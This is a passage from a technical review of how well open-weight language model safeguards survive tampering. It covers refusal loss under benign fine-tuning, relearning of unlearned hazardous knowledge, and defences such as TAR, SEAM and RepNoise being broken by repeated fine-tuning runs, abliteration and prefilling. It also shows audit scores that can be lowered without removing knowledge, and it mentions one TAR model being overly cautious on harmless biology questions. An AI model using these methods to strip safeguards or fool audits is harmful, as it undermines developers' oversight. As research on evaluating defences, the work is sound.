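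The theory assumes that training follows the gradient continuously, whereas real fine-tuning takes finite steps, usually with an algorithm that rescales the gradient. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, that *t* is small, and that the sensitive subspace does not rotate so fast that it cancels the drift. Finally, it assumes the coupling γ, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because the calculation takes too much computation for models of this size. Their description of the damage as structurally inevitable therefore applies only to tasks that have the coupling.

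The proof has a gap. The quadratic approximation leaves a remainder that can be as large as a constant times *t*³, and the proof subtracts it from a term proportional to *t*⁴. For small *t* the remainder can be larger than that term (at *t* = 0.1, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001), so the fourth-power law does not follow without a further argument that the remainder is smaller along the path. The two-quantity example avoids the problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The gap does not undermine the bending mechanism, but it makes the exponent less certain.

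### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues turned the quadratic loss into a score. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and used the results to estimate *F* separately for each weight matrix. A few eigenvalues dominated in every matrix, as the theory requires. This is partly because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, but the eigenvalues fell off steeply even among the largest.

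For a weight change Δ and the random projection *R*,

Overlap Score = (*R*Δ)ᵀ *F* (*R*Δ).

They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, both by adjusting every weight and with LoRA. A language model then rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama 3.2, all weights | Llama 3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
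| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to cause harm | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

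When every weight was free to change, the two kinds of bad advice had Overlap Scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the summaries, random Alpaca examples and mathematics problems scored much lower. The chosen Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the bad advice, but their scores did not stand out from those of the benign data. Springer and colleagues suspect that the cause is noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples. The mathematics problems also did more damage than their low scores would suggest, raising Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42, which is closer to the result for the bad advice than to the result for the summaries.

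With LoRA, the score no longer clearly tracked harmfulness. One possible reason is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so a Fisher matrix computed beforehand no longer describes the relevant ones. This is a serious problem for predicting tampering because many attackers would use LoRA. The LoRA results for Llama 3.2 also count against the claim that fine-tuning inevitably makes a model more harmful, because training on summaries or mathematics left its harmfulness at 1.10, no higher than before.

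The score's formula contains Δ, the weight change that fine-tuning has already produced. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, using only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix, but by the time an auditor has Δ, the fine-tuned model exists and the auditor can simply test whether it refuses. The score therefore ranks fine-tuning tasks for a given model, not untouched models. Comparing its values between models would be risky, because doubling the length of Δ quadruples the score regardless of how fragile the safeguard is.

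Only the Fisher matrix is available before any tampering, and its largest eigenvalue could serve as a score for the released model. The score would be useful if models with higher scores lost their safeguards sooner.

### Sharpness that appears after release

Measurements by Guo and colleagues complicate this idea. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version with further safety training on about 10,000 refusals, and the safety-trained version after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. For each weight matrix, they estimated the Fisher information from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They also estimated it from 100 science questions paired with correct answers, using a version trained on science questions, before and after the same kind of fine-tuning.

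In the original model, safety curvature was more concentrated than curvature for the science questions. The top direction accounted for 49 per cent of the total over the 64 largest eigenvalues, compared with 27 per cent for science. The further safety training then lowered the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on harmless examples flattened the middle layers still more, but it raised the safety curvature of one matrix in the last layer by a factor of 11.2. The same matrix's curvature for the science task rose by a factor of only 1.2.

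Guo and colleagues interpret this as a routing failure, in which the model still represents a request as harmful but its late layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. To test this, they copied the activation at the first position of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying it at the last layer restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin (the gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying words), and copying in the opposite direction eliminated refusal in the safe model.

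The patching result is weaker evidence for a late-layer fault than it looks. The activation after the last layer contains the contributions of every earlier layer, and only a rescaling and the conversion to words follow it. Inserting it would therefore restore nearly the whole margin no matter where in the network the damage occurred. The swap's effect grew with depth, which fits the routing account but also fits damage spread over many layers.

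The ease of recovery is better evidence that the model keeps the ability to refuse. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights, cut the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model with the most safety training. In a version trained on only 256 safety examples, the phrase cut it from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. Almost any language model is likely to continue an apology with a refusal, so this second test is weaker evidence of stored safety than the first.

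In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) mapped the loss of Llama 3 8B along two directions before and after fine-tuning. The pattern of curvature differed by only 1.46 per cent for harmful content, against 20.37 per cent for general instructions. This is compatible with the rise in sharpness, because their measure is based on a correlation, which ignores scale. If all the curvature had risen elevenfold, the difference would have been zero. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the underlying safety structure in place.

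### What a flat reading means

The model with extra safety training was about a hundred times flatter than the original, but it was not as hard to damage as an auditor would expect if flatness meant resistance. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it complied with 59.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 75.4 per cent for the original. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 67.6 and 71.2 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B, for which Guo and colleagues give no comparable curvature figures, showed no benefit from the same safety training after 100 examples (67.5 per cent with it, 63.6 without).

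In these runs, full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered the Llama models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 20 to 25 per cent. The runs would therefore fail a rule that allows an attack to reduce capability by at most 10 per cent. After 100 examples with LoRA, a gentler update, the heavily safety-trained Llama lost no MMLU accuracy and complied with only 11.0 per cent of harmful requests. After 5,000 examples, it complied with 31.2 per cent.

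Part of the flatness may come from how Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher information. The derivation above averages over answers sampled from the model, but they used fixed refusals from the same collection that supplied the safety training. When a model already gives a text high probability, its gradient on that text is small. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability *p*. The squared gradient for the refusal is (1 − *p*)², which falls a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The true Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), which falls only about fivefold, from 0.25 to 0.0475.

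Conversely, when fine-tuning makes refusals less probable, their gradients grow and the measured curvature rises. The elevenfold increase could therefore be a result of lost refusals as much as a cause. The location of the rise, in the last layer and not the middle ones, is still informative. But a low reading on a released model may mean little more than that the model refuses confidently, which an ordinary refusal test would also show.

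Springer's and Guo's accounts can both hold, with some adjustment. Springer's condition requires curvature to concentrate in a few directions but allows the minimum λ to be small. In the two-quantity example, dividing λ by 100 while keeping *k* fixed makes training take about 3.2 times as long (100^(1/4)) to do the same damage. Flattening would then delay the loss of refusals by a modest factor, which is at least consistent with the small benefit in Llama. But Springer and colleagues also assume that the Fisher matrix changes little during training. If the curvature rises elevenfold as the weights drift into sensitive directions, the loss should grow faster than the fourth power of time, and a calculation based on the released weights would underestimate it.

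Existing measurements cannot show whether this happens. Guo and colleagues compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, which took 25 updates according to their settings. Two measurements are not enough to estimate an exponent or determine whether curvature or refusals changed first.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive both fast loss and fast recovery from the way training shifts the probabilities of aligned and misaligned answers, so curvature may not be needed to explain them. Their theory predicts that safety training on a narrow set of responses produces a stronger pull back towards the earlier behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B base models on refusals that ranged from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later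 fine-tuning used ordinary instructions. Among models that currently behaved alike, those with longer earlier training in a behaviour returned to it faster. The forces in the theory are too complex to measure directly in large models, so these experiments check only its qualitative predictions. An auditor with access to the developer's data could measure the variety of the refusals much more easily than a Fisher matrix.

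An auditor could also fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on harmless text and see whether the curvature around its weights rises. But counting the copy's refusals takes less work and is more direct. Measuring the curvature would add useful information only if it rose several updates before the copy began refusing less often.

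## Predicting whether unlearned knowledge will return

Unlearning, unlike refusal training, is supposed to leave a model unable to give a harmful answer even if it stops refusing. Ideally, the model then behaves as if its developer had retrained it from scratch without the unwanted text. Retraining a large model costs too much, so developers adjust the finished weights instead. Knowledge that seems gone afterward often returns under a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model further to restore it.

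Developers have more information for predicting whether unlearned knowledge will return than for predicting how easily refusal can be removed. They still have the model from before unlearning, and can compare its weights with those of the unlearned model to see what changed.

### How developers make a model forget

The common methods start from a forget set, which contains the unwanted text, and usually a retain set, which represents everything the model should keep. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the forget set less probable. This can wreck the rest of the model, so a variant called GradDiff also trains on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answers as rejected ones and pushes their probability below what a frozen copy of the original model assigns them. RMU, described earlier, scrambles the model's internal representation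 of the unwanted text. Pruning sets to zero the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set.

A model can stop producing an answer without losing the information behind it. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) applied gradient ascent to a Llama 3 8B model until its answers no longer overlapped with the ones it was meant to forget, but the pattern of its activations on the subject hardly changed.

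### Why the knowledge comes back

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the training data does not contain the forgotten text. After training on public medical articles, an unlearned model gave harmful information about bioweapons. Another recited memorised passages word for word after training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter. They concluded that unlearning had suppressed the models' outputs without removing the knowledge.

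One explanation is that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. Training on a few of those facts, or on other text that uses the route, then reopens it for the rest. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides some support for this idea, since fine-tuning models on forgotten biology also restored their forgotten knowledge of computer security, and vice versa.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divides a model's representations of the forgotten text into directions and shows, under a linear approximation, that each returns to its original state during relearning at a rate proportional to its variance. If one direction has four times the variance of another, it will have recovered 59 per cent of what it lost (1 − 0.8⁴) by the time the other has recovered 20 per cent. Unlearning that mostly alters the highest-variance directions is therefore the easiest to reverse.

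It is less settled how unrelated the new data can be and still restore unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025) found that all its harmless datasets partly reversed unlearning, and that those overlapping more with the unlearned data reversed it more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to shared sentence structure, so text on another subject can also restore the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, however, irrelevant samples failed to restore knowledge in models unlearned by methods like RMU, while a small number of relevant samples restored it fully. A test on one unrelated dataset could easily miss that the knowledge can return.

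### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in small image classifiers because retraining them for comparison takes little compute. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Ordinary pictures would not have worked, because a model retrained without them would still recognise them.

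A model retrained without the unusual pictures classified about half of them correctly, and further training on the retain set did not change that. Several unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on these pictures to about 50 per cent. But when Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of these pictures, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Accuracy recovered somewhat less when they used new images instead of the retain set, so part of the recovery depended on repeating the original training data.

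Siddiqui and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods, including three they designed to separate the unlearned model from the original. The methods that resisted relearning best had moved the weights furthest, measured by the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights, while the most vulnerable methods had barely moved them.

Their other measure was linear mode connectivity, which tests models along the straight line between two sets of weights:

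mixed weights = (1 − *t*) × original + *t* × unlearned, for *t* from 0 to 1.

Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all the way between them, and there is a barrier if it collapses. There was a barrier for the retrained model and for methods with some resistance to relearning, but not for a vulnerable method called SCRUB. Distance between the weights predicted resistance more reliably than barriers did. A method that deliberately raised the loss at the midpoint created a large barrier but moved the weights rather little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further.

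The most resistant defences directly increase the distance between the model's weights and their original values. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on the retain set. Another rewards distance from the original weights while training on the retain set. Both were much harder to reverse than earlier methods, but the methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

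An unlearned model's weights can move further from the original's without any forgetting. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetries of this kind to move unlearned models away from the originals as a defence against privacy attacks. Random noise also increases the distance. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) added noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until its weights had moved a distance of 404, close to the 443 of the paper's own unlearning method. The noise lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, so the model had almost nothing to relearn, but an auditor relying on distance would have rated it robust.

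### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, look for a straight or curved path between two unlearned versions of the same original model, such that every model along the path keeps the retained knowledge and lacks the forgotten knowledge. Such paths were common in language models.

Unlearning quality got worse as the paths became smoother. The largest barrier fell from 18.1 for a one-billion-parameter model with a 1 per cent forget set to zero for an eight-billion-parameter model with a 10 per cent forget set. Models on the same path could also differ greatly. Along a path between two RMU models, ordinary measures of forgetting hardly changed, but a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100, where zero is ideal.

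Cheng and Amiri also tested models along the straight line from the original model's weights to the unlearned model's. Along this line, the models first stopped reciting the unwanted text and only later lost the knowledge it contained. Cheng and Amiri call this pattern "first suppress, then unlearn". An unlearning run that stops early could therefore pass a recitation test and still leave the knowledge in place.

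They improved resistance to relearning by averaging the weights of two NPO models and three models on the path between them. The averaged model lost less of its unlearning when they fine-tuned it on general encyclopedia text. But they did not test whether the smoothness of a path predicts relearning across models. Siddiqui's version of the test, which uses the path between the original and unlearned models, also transfers poorly to language models. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in any of 42 checkpoints (saved models) from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and their own pruning method, so the test could not rank them.

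### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues propose the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which measures where the weights changed rather than how much. It requires the original model, the unlearned model and 128 text samples from each of the forget and retain sets.

Each weight in a layer multiplies one number in the layer's input, called its input channel. The first step is to run both sets of samples through the original model and record how active each channel is. With *f* for a channel's activity on the forget set and *r* for its activity on the retain set, a weight *w* has two importance values:

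forget importance = |*w*| × *f* / *r*

retain importance = |*w*| × *r* / *f*

The next step is to square the change that unlearning made to each weight. The score is then

FRAG = cosine(forget importance, squared changes) − cosine(retain importance, squared changes).

Four weights of size 1 are enough to show the calculation:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity on forget set | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
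| Activity on retain set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Forget importance | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Retain importance | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Both lists of importance values have Euclidean length 4.25. Suppose unlearning changes only weight 1, by 0.5. The squared changes are (0.25, 0, 0, 0), and their cosines with the two lists are 4 / 4.25 = 0.94 and 0.25 / 4.25 = 0.06, so FRAG is 0.88. Now suppose unlearning changes all four weights by 0.5. Both cosines are 6.25 / (4.25 × 2) = 0.74, so FRAG is zero. The second edit moves the weights twice as far (1.0 against 0.5), so it rates better than the first by distance but worse by FRAG.

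The first edit should resist fine-tuning because of how weights are updated. The gradient for a weight equals the activity of its input channel times the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If a channel is inactive on the retain set, the gradient for its weights is zero, so training on the retain set cannot restore them.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument for this protection holds only for small changes, and that an attacker with some of the forgotten text will make the silent channels active again. A channel that is quiet but not silent, like that of weight 1 in the example, is also less protected than its small gradient suggests. Most of the attacks in the paper use AdamW, an algorithm that rescales each weight's gradient and so partly compensates for its small size.

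### The test on 30 checkpoints

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Since no other text mentions these authors, researchers can train a model on them, make it forget some, and compare it with a model that never learned about the forgotten ones. Chen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 models of one and three billion parameters, making them forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. They measured knowledge by extraction strength, where a value of 0.7 means that a model given the first 30 per cent of an answer can complete the rest exactly.

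They fine-tuned 30 checkpoints, from five unlearning methods, for one pass through the combined forget and retain sets. Higher scores are meant to indicate less relearning, so a useful score should correlate negatively with the rise in extraction strength. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Some of the checkpoints came from Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which Chen and colleagues built on the same principle as FRAG. Without those checkpoints, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

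The paper's detailed results do not support the figure of −0.74. They list the score, distance and relearning for each of the 24 remaining checkpoints, which come from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and an older method called Selective Pruning. Rank correlations calculated from these values match the reported −0.10 for distance but are only about −0.30 for FRAG. Rounding in the printed scores could bring the FRAG correlation to −0.38 at most. Chen and colleagues may have used different scores for their correlation, but the published scores predict relearning much less well than −0.74 implies.

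Even this weaker correlation depends on the six Selective Pruning checkpoints. Across the other 18, it is about +0.1, so FRAG was no use for ranking the methods Chen and colleagues call dense, which spread small changes over many weights. Leaving out FRP also does not fully remove the circularity, because Selective Pruning chooses weights by comparing activity on the two sets, much as FRAG does.

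### A ranking that runs the wrong way

The paper's main table shows the failure more clearly. It averages over the three forget sets and over attacks that use the retain set, the forget set or both. FRAG is multiplied by 100 here, as in the paper. Utility measures retained ability before the attacks. Models that never saw the forget set have a utility of 0.596 (1B) and 0.658 (3B).

| Method | FRAG, 1B | Relearning, 1B | Utility, 1B | FRAG, 3B | Relearning, 3B | Utility, 3B |
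|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.487 | 0.002 | 0.106 | 0.663 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.199 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.384 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 0.267 | 0.584 |
| RMU | 0.004 | 0.420 | 0.561 | 0.007 | 0.284 | 0.664 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.393 | 0.079 | 0.486 | 0.941 | 0.204 | 0.589 |
| FRP | 3.159 | 0.029 | 0.384 | 3.538 | 0.049 | 0.499 |

Among the four dense methods, relearning increases with the FRAG score in both models. RMU has the highest score and the most relearning, while NPO has the lowest or tied-lowest score and the least relearning. An auditor who used FRAG to choose among these methods would have picked RMU, the worst of the four. The scores differ very little, so the reversal is probably noise.

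Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that FRAG distinguishes methods that target particular weights from dense ones "far more sharply than it ranks dense methods among themselves". But even that distinction can mislead. The larger model relearned about half as much after NPO as after Selective Pruning and kept more utility, even though NPO's score was several hundred times lower. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the random noise that had unlearned almost nothing scored 0.39, twice as much as RMU.

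### What the robust models lose

FRP zeroes a small share of the weights (3 per cent in the standard setting) that rank high for the forget set and low for the retain set. Its results are the best evidence that placement matters. When Chen and colleagues compared one-billion-parameter models of similar utility, the FRP models relearned 1.9 to 4.9 times less than the RMU models.

FRP considerably reduces a model's utility. The FRP models in the table lost 36 per cent of their utility at one billion parameters and 24 per cent at three billion, relative to the models that never saw the forget set. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FRP lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent, more than the 10 per cent loss that TamperBench allows an attacker. The model still answered 42.9 per cent of the cybersecurity questions correctly, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.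 After fine-tuning on the retain set, this fell slightly to 41.7 per cent, whereas the RMU model's accuracy rose from 47.9 to 55.2 per cent.

More training also weakens the protection. In a one-billion-parameter model, ten passes through both sets raised extraction strength from 0.06 to 0.75 after FRP and from 0.09 to 0.82 after NPO. A model that had never seen the forget set reached 0.37, so part of the gain was new learning. After one pass, extraction strength had risen by 0.06 for FRP and 0.05 for NPO. This NPO checkpoint differed from the one in the main comparison, where extraction strength rose by 0.30 with the same method, model size, forget set and attack. The training settings of an unlearning run can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

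FRAG takes 25 seconds to compute for the one-billion-parameter model and about four minutes for the 14-billion-parameter one. The shortest relearning attack takes about half an hour on the smaller model and just over an hour on the larger one, so the score saves an auditor little time. An outside auditor also needs the forget set and the original weights. For a hazardous subject, those are the weights of the model that the developer decided not to release.

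### Signs of knowledge in the activations

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, look for the forgotten knowledge itself. They translate activations from the middle and later layers into words, using a linear approximation of what the remaining layers would do. They then count how often a forgotten author's name ranks among the top ten candidates even though the model does not produce it. Their score, J-Access, is scaled so that 1 matches the original model and 0 matches a model that never saw the forget set.

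Of 398 public models unlearned on TOFU, 85 per cent had more access to the forgotten names than the model that never saw them, and the median J-Access score was 0.69. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned a subset on some forgotten authors and tested the models on others. Models with higher scores recovered more of the forgotten knowledge (a rank correlation of +0.35) and needed fewer steps to do so (−0.70). The correlation with steps is more useful because it concerns effort. However, the correlation with recovery dropped to +0.18 among models that had passed the standard test of forgetting, the ones a developer would consider releasing. J-Access was also no better than chance at predicting which facts would return, as one would expect if relearning reopens a route that the facts share.

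Calculating the score requires a model that was never trained on the forget set. TOFU provides one, but a developer who had such a model would not need unlearning.

Correlations between other internal measures and recovery are hard to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between internal change on the target subject and later recovery across 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this correlation arises because models that had unlearned nothing had nothing to recover. Peleg and colleagues found that scattered activations correlated with less recovery when the attacker supplied examples in the prompt (−0.51), but a related measure of scatter correlated with more recovery when the attacker altered the activations (+0.48). They did not test fine-tuning, so either correlation could have a different sign in a relearning attack.

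Song and colleagues also tested whether training a model to have a low J-Access score would make unlearning more durable. With the strongest penalty, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28 to 39 per cent. The training had lowered the score without removing the knowledge. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the developer did not train the model to achieve it.

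## Auditing models trained to resist tampering

Some developers train a model to resist tampering, usually by attacking it during training and adjusting it to withstand the attacks that worked. This complicates an audit because the training only rewards resistance to particular attacks. The model may have just become harder to fine-tune while keeping every capability an attacker wants.

### Training against simulated attacks

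The best-known method is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning similar to RMU. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for a few steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
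2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy is. For refusal, this loss is low if the copy still prefers refusing to complying.
3. Change the original weights, not the copy, so that the same attack would achieve less next time. This is the outer update.

The outer update minimises

harm(attack(θ)) + λ × capability loss(θ).

The capability loss combines the model's prediction error on harmless text with how far its activations on that text have moved from the original model's. The weight λ sets how much capability counts relative to resistance. In a 2026 replication, each simulated attack lasted only 4 to 16 steps. A real attacker may take thousands, so TAR works only if resistance to short attacks carries over to long ones.

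SEAM, a 2025 method for making self-destructing models, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's ordinary performance. It trains the model so that the gradient on harmful answers points away from the gradient on ordinary ones. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, a step of 0.1 that lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 also raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. Two further loss terms make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable.

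Other defences disrupt the model's representations. RepNoise (representation noising) pushes each layer's activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Circuit breaking makes such activations orthogonal to their original direction and tries to keep activations on harmless text unchanged. Both aim to destroy the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on.

### Repeating the attacks

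In the original tests, a RepNoise model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR's developers reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published models, mostly using attacks that the developers had said each defence could withstand.

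Random variation between runs was enough to break both RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise code had presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, the most harmful run at two of the three step sizes left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three of TAR's own attacks, two of which had reportedly failed completely. In each case, the most successful of five runs raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60 per cent, close to the model's level before unlearning. An attacker can keep trying, and an attack that works one time in five has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

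Implementation also mattered, as attacks run with a widely used training library broke both defences more consistently than attacks run with the defenders' own code. TAR's developers had reported an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings, and one of them, using LoRA, had already largely broken the safeguard. The average obscures the result of the most effective attack, which an attacker would choose.

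The prompt format changed the result even without an attack. On the first published TAR model, accuracy with the usual format was near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When Qi and colleagues added the model's own chat formatting and took the answers from its free-text responses, accuracy rose above 45 per cent. A later version fixed this, but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

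They also examined why TAR resisted some attacks. In the first few steps of those runs, the gradients became extremely large and the loss rose sharply, which probably damaged the model too badly for it to learn anything. When training started more stably, the loss fell smoothly and the model recovered the knowledge. TAR had apparently made the start of fine-tuning unstable without removing that knowledge.

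### Attacks that need no training

A defence against fine-tuning may do nothing against attacks that don't use fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested SEAM and TAR against abliteration, which edits out a refusal direction, and prefilling, which supplies the opening words of a compliant answer. Neither attack requires gradients. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after abliteration.

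| Benchmark | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13, 85 | 2, 73 | 5, 26 |
| AdvBench | 5, 97 | 0, 96 | 4, 62 |
| HarmBench | 7, 97 | 1, 93 | 29, 33 |

Prefilling did much less at this size, adding at most nine points to the rate for either defended model.

The figures after abliteration count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it, which overstates the attack's success. With a single edit chosen beforehand on other prompts, the SEAM model still answered 58 per cent of the BeaverTails requests, but the TAR model answered only 6 per cent, barely more than without any edit. It is unclear how well TAR resists abliteration, however, because the paper's figures vary widely. For what it describes as the same search on HarmBench, the paper reports 33 per cent in one place and 77 per cent in another. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails,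 where another model judged the answers, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83 per cent of the time.

TAR greatly reduced the model's capability, as it did in TamperBench. The model scored 47.4 per cent on MMLU with TAR, compared with 63.0 with SEAM and 68.0 with no defence. TAR itself would fail a rule that limits an attacker to a 10 per cent loss of capability.

Abliteration lowered the SEAM model's MMLU accuracy by only 1.5 points, even though SEAM deliberately entangles harmful and ordinary training, which should make the safeguards hard to separate from the model's capabilities. SEAM makes the gradients of the two kinds of training oppose each other, so an attacker who follows the harmful gradient also reduces capability. Abliteration avoids this penalty because it edits out a direction instead of following that gradient.

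Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each update, ART abliterates a copy of the model at whichever layer makes harmful answers most probable, then changes the original weights to make such answers less probable in the edited copy. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent, but the model also began refusing 11 per cent of harmless requests. Adding ART to SEAM lowered abliteration's success rate from 80 to 64 per cent, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76 to 55 per cent.

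On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone reduced abliteration's success rate from 99 to 65 per cent but left fine-tuning's unchanged at about 77 per cent. With TAR and ART together, the rates were 67 per cent for abliteration and 43 per cent for fine-tuning. Training against an attack therefore helps mainly against that attack, so an auditor needs to try attacks that the developer did not try.

### Conditioning as a built-in obstacle

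Some defences target the geometry of the loss. Suppose the harmful loss is a quadratic bowl that curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. In a direction with curvature *c*, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η*c*, where η is the step size. If η is larger than 2 divided by the greatest curvature, the error in the steepest direction grows. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, which makes progress slow in the gentlest direction.

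The condition number κ is the greatest curvature divided by the smallest. At the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the error, in the worst case, by

(κ − 1) / (κ + 1).

For κ = 10 this is 0.818, and cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 23 steps. For κ = 1,000 it is 0.998, and the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use this to define model immunisation. An immunised model's condition number is large for a harmful task and no larger than before for other tasks, and the model still performs well. They analyse an attacker who trains only a final linear layer on top of frozen features. For a linear model, the curvature matrix is then θᵀ*K*θ, where θ turns inputs into features and *K* describes how the attacker's data vary.

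Whether immunisation is possible depends on the angle between the directions in which the two datasets vary most. Suppose the harmful data have *K* = diag(4, 1), with four times as much curvature along the first axis as along the second, and the harmless data have *K* = diag(1, 4), so both condition numbers are 4. Doubling the first feature multiplies curvature along that axis by four. The harmful task then has diag(16, 1), with a condition number of 16, and the harmless task has diag(4, 4), with a condition number of 1. If both datasets varied most along the same axis, this kind of stretching would raise or lower both condition numbers together, so immunisation requires a kind of separability, this time between datasets.

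On house-price data, the method of Zheng and colleagues raised the harmful task's condition number, κ, about 19-fold and cut the other task's to about a twentieth of its original value. The effect was smaller on deep image classifiers, where pictures of cars stood in for the harmful task. In ResNet18, κ for that task rose 2.4-fold, and accuracy on the model's original task fell from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent. In a vision transformer, κ rose 7.9-fold with no loss of accuracy. Since the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, even a 7.9-fold increase is a modest delay. Zheng and colleagues did not test language models, or attackers who also retrain the features.

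### Flat regions

Training can be fast even when the condition number is large. For example, the loss ½(1,000*a*² + *b*²) has κ = 1,000, but if all the error is in *a*, a single gradient step of size 1/1,000 removes it. The figure of 2,300 steps applies only when much of the error is in *b*, the gentle direction.

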